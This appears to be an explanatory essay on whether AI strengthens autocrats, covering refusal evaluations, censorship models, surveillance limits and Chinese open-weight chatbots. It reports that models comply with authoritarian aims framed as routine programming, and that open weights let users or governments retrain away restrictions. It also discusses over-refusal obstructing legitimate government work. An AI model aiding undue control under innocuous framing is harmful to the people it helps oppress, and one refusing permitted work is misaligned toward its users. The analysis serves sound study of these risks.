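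If people's refusal to obey has limited autocrats, it matters whether AI refuses too. In March 2026, political scientist Andrew Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested five models on 138 scenarios, each with a request that would help someone gain undue control over others. Claude and ChatGPT resisted every direct request, and Gemini resisted most of them. Grok complied with half and DeepSeek with nearly 80 per cent. When the request looked like routine programming, all five almost always complied, even though the surrounding project had an obviously authoritarian purpose. *The Alignment Tax*, a blog post by Live in the Future, reports a later round with 20 models, in which refusal rates ranged from 91 per cent for Claude Fable 5 to zero for Llama 4 Maverick.

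DeepSeek's result is surprising because the Chinese models in Liu and colleagues' tests refused most requests of this kind. Many of Hall's requests sound more like ordinary administration than election rigging does, which may explain the difference. Other AI models scored the answers to Hall's requests, and human raters had not yet checked them.

Such refusals probably wouldn't stop a determined government, which could download an open model and retrain it. Hall accepts that the test can't show what officials or company insiders with special access could do. Hall also sees a case against refusing, because the same request can serve a tax office or a secret police force, and a model that refused anything suspicious would obstruct legitimate government and let companies overrule elected officials.

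### A ruler who misjudges the crowd

The main argument against censorship making authoritarian rule more durable is that it keeps rulers ignorant too. In late 1989, Romania's leader, Nicolae Ceauşescu, addressed a crowd in Bucharest that party officials had assembled, expecting its support. The crowd jeered, and within four days he was dead. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) treats this as an example of a problem described by the economist Ronald Wintrobe, which is that the more people fear a ruler, the less the ruler knows about what they think.

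Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *A Model of Censorship, Propaganda, and Repression*, had already worked out how much a ruler should censor under these conditions. In their model, things are going either well or badly. Citizens initially put the chance that things are going well at p, but they obey only if they think it is at least x, which is higher. The government chooses q, the share of bad news that it blocks. Blocked news reaches neither the citizens nor the government, perhaps because local officials don't report what they delete, or because frightened people never write it down. When citizens hear no bad news, they put the chance that things are going well at

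p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × q)

They obey as long as this is at least x, so the government can't let q rise above

p × (1 − x) ÷ ((1 − p) × x)

Suppose that 40 of a country's 100 towns are well run and 60 are badly run, and that people obey if they think there is at least an even chance that their town is well run. The limit on q is then two-thirds, so the government blocks bad news from 40 of the 60 badly run towns. That leaves 80 towns that hear no bad news. Half of them are well run, which is just enough for people there to obey. Bad news gets out in the other 20 towns, and the government represses those. It can broadcast nothing but praise for itself everywhere, because it secures obedience through censorship and repression.

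If the government blocked all the bad news, people would learn nothing from silence, as in Shadmehr and Bernhardt's model. They would still put the chance at 40 per cent and disobey. The government wouldn't know which towns were badly run either, so it would have to repress all 100 or win people over with partly true propaganda. Either option would be worse for the government than repressing 20 towns.

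Better censorship therefore helps this government only up to a point. If weak filters let it block the news from only 30 badly run towns, it would have to repress the other 30. AI that let it block the news from ten more would spare it ten crackdowns, but blocking the news from more than 40 would leave it worse off.

Rulers can also survive without knowing how much support they have. In the 2024 model, a more repressive state makes signs of public support less believable, but it can also mobilise its security forces more easily. Mildly repressive rulers can take expressions of support at face value. Very repressive rulers ignore them and mobilise every time, even when this is unnecessary, and so stay in power. Moderately repressive rulers are at risk because they trust expressions of support without being sure they are sincere. Partly competitive elections can reduce this risk by revealing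 some discontent in a controlled way.

### Training a censor on silence

Repression also deprives censorship software of examples to learn from, which the political scientist Eddie Yang calls the authoritarian data problem. A filter learns which posts to delete by studying posts people have written, and under heavy repression people write few sensitive ones. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023) explains that the data record what Chinese citizens will say in public after decades of censorship, which may be quite different from what they believe.

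Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) quotes the results of an experiment by Yang that used data on Chinese censorship. The AI was less accurate at censoring where there had been more censorship and repression. Its accuracy fell further in a crisis, when people say what they really think, and more data didn't easily fix the problem.

Text from freer countries did help improve tools of repression. Yang and Roberts (2023), in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, describe an exchange in which censored text affects models built in democracies, while uncensored text improves those tools. The Hong Kong activist Nathan Law (2026), in *China’s AI-Empowered Censorship*, is less convinced that foreign text helps much, because the coded language people use on Weibo has little in common with posts on X. He reports that human reviewers still decide ambiguous cases.

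A filter may not miss a new topic for long. In September 2025, microphones at a parade in Beijing picked up Xi and Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. Discussion on Chinese platforms rose sharply before censors suppressed it, and Law describes a WeChat user whose private joke about immortality never reached a colleague. No filter could have covered that topic in advance, but censors only had to notice it and add a few phrases to the filter.

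Chatbots probably suffer less from the data problem than social media does. On social media, people can get past a filter with a pun that their friends understand, but a chatbot user needs the model to understand the question, and a filter built on the same model could then understand it too. However, a censored model may refuse to work as a censor, as Doubao usually did when Liu and colleagues asked it to classify requests about political organising in China.

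### Whether monitoring restores what rulers lose

Chatbots could also help rulers recover some of the information they lose through censorship. People type worries into a private chat that they would never post, and the company can record a question even when the chatbot refuses to answer it. This works only while people keep asking. Resigned users have stopped asking, and users on the displacement route may never think of the question. The most informative users are those who don't realise that anyone is censoring or watching them. A ruler who wants to learn from chatbot logs therefore has a reason, besides avoiding backlash, to prefer covert censorship. It isn't publicly known whether China's government uses the logs this way.

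Anastasopoulos and Lian doubt that AI can reliably identify a ruler's opponents, because any such system needs a threshold for deciding who is dangerous. A low threshold flags many innocent people and a high one misses real opponents, a trade-off they call the calibration dilemma. Suppose a system is 99 per cent accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It will catch nearly all ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one flagged person in a thousand is a threat. People also change their behaviour once they know what the system looks for, and local officials adjust the figures to please their superiors. In Henan in 2022, officials reportedly turned bank depositors' Covid health codes red to stop them travelling to a protest.

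The arithmetic is convincing for a system that looks for individuals, but it matters less to a ruler who only wants to know where people are unhappy. If questions about petitions in one city rise from 20 a day to 400, officials can anticipate unrest without identifying anyone. Some rulers may also accept the false alarms. Pan told Truex that Chinese officials have incentives to tolerate many of them to avoid missing anyone. Pan also said that the 2022 protests broke out because the lockdowns had disrupted daily life for a large share of the population. Surveillance that troubles only a few people might never provoke such a reaction, and Roberts added that more accurate surveillance could cause less backlash.

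Anastasopoulos and Lian also argue that a regime benefits from seeming to see more than it does, which they call the "panopticon bluff". People who see the system fail may stop fearing it. This would be a greater threat to a regime that relies on resignation than to one that relies on displacement. But a regime can survive without the bluff. In January 2026, Iranians protested in all 31 provinces despite the cameras, and the government stayed in power by shooting protesters. The death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

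Gehlbach and colleagues find, more surprisingly, that private information needn't help a ruler at all. Suppose monitoring secretly reveals 20 of the 60 badly run towns. The government can block all the bad news and repress those 20. People in the other 80 towns see that they haven't been repressed, infer that half of such towns are well run, and obey as before. The government represses as often as it did without monitoring and gains nothing. This result depends on citizens knowing how much the government censors and seeing whom it represses. A government that could hide its repression, as in Titova and colleagues' model, might gain more from what it learned.

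### Chinese models abroad

Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so people all over the world can run them. Overt censorship loses most of its political use abroad, but covert censorship still works. A student in Jakarta who asks a downloaded copy of DeepSeek about Tiananmen may get a refusal, but this reveals almost nothing about Indonesia's government and gives the student no reason to fear it. If anything, the refusal shows that the subject is sensitive in China. A slanted answer about Xinjiang, however, can mislead a reader in Jakarta as easily as one in Shanghai.

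That may improve China's image, but it does little to protect other autocrats, whose scandals aren't among the subjects that Chinese developers avoid. Those autocrats would have to add their own restrictions. Carrozza and colleagues argue that AI may help established autocracies less than governments that are still becoming authoritarian, because the latter can buy surveillance systems that China took decades to build. Such a government could also download a chatbot and adapt it to its own needs at little cost.

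Open weights also make censorship easier to remove. Pan points out that users can retrain a model or alter its internals to counteract the political restrictions. Someone in China with the right skills could run such a copy at home, where no company filters or logs the conversation. Few people will do this, and a copy that no longer refuses may still give slanted answers.

Observers disagree about whether censorship is slowing the spread of Chinese AI models. IANS's *Chinese AI models lack credible data due to censorship* (2026) summarises an East Asia Forum article that calls censorship a "stability tax" on China's AI ambitions. It gives estimates of 171 million downloads of DeepSeek's app in 2025 and 35 million in the first half of 2026, and notes that Australia, Taiwan and Italy have barred DeepSeek from government systems. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese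 AI* (2026) takes the opposite view. Many people expected censorship to cripple Chinese models after Baidu's disappointing launch of Ernie in 2023, but DeepSeek and others went on to compete worldwide.

The download figures are weak evidence that censorship drives customers away. They compare a full year with half a year, and 2025 included the burst of publicity around DeepSeek's R1 model. People who already have the app don't need to download it again, and those who left may have preferred a rival product. The East Asia Forum article itself says that developers often choose Chinese open models because they perform comparably at a lower cost. A programmer who uses one to fix code will rarely see a political refusal, while a government ministry has more reason to worry about slant and who controls the company.

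If Chinese companies lose foreign customers because of censorship, they have a commercial reason to ask for looser rules. But they could offer a less restricted model abroad and keep the censored one at home, which might win back those customers without giving anyone in China fuller answers.
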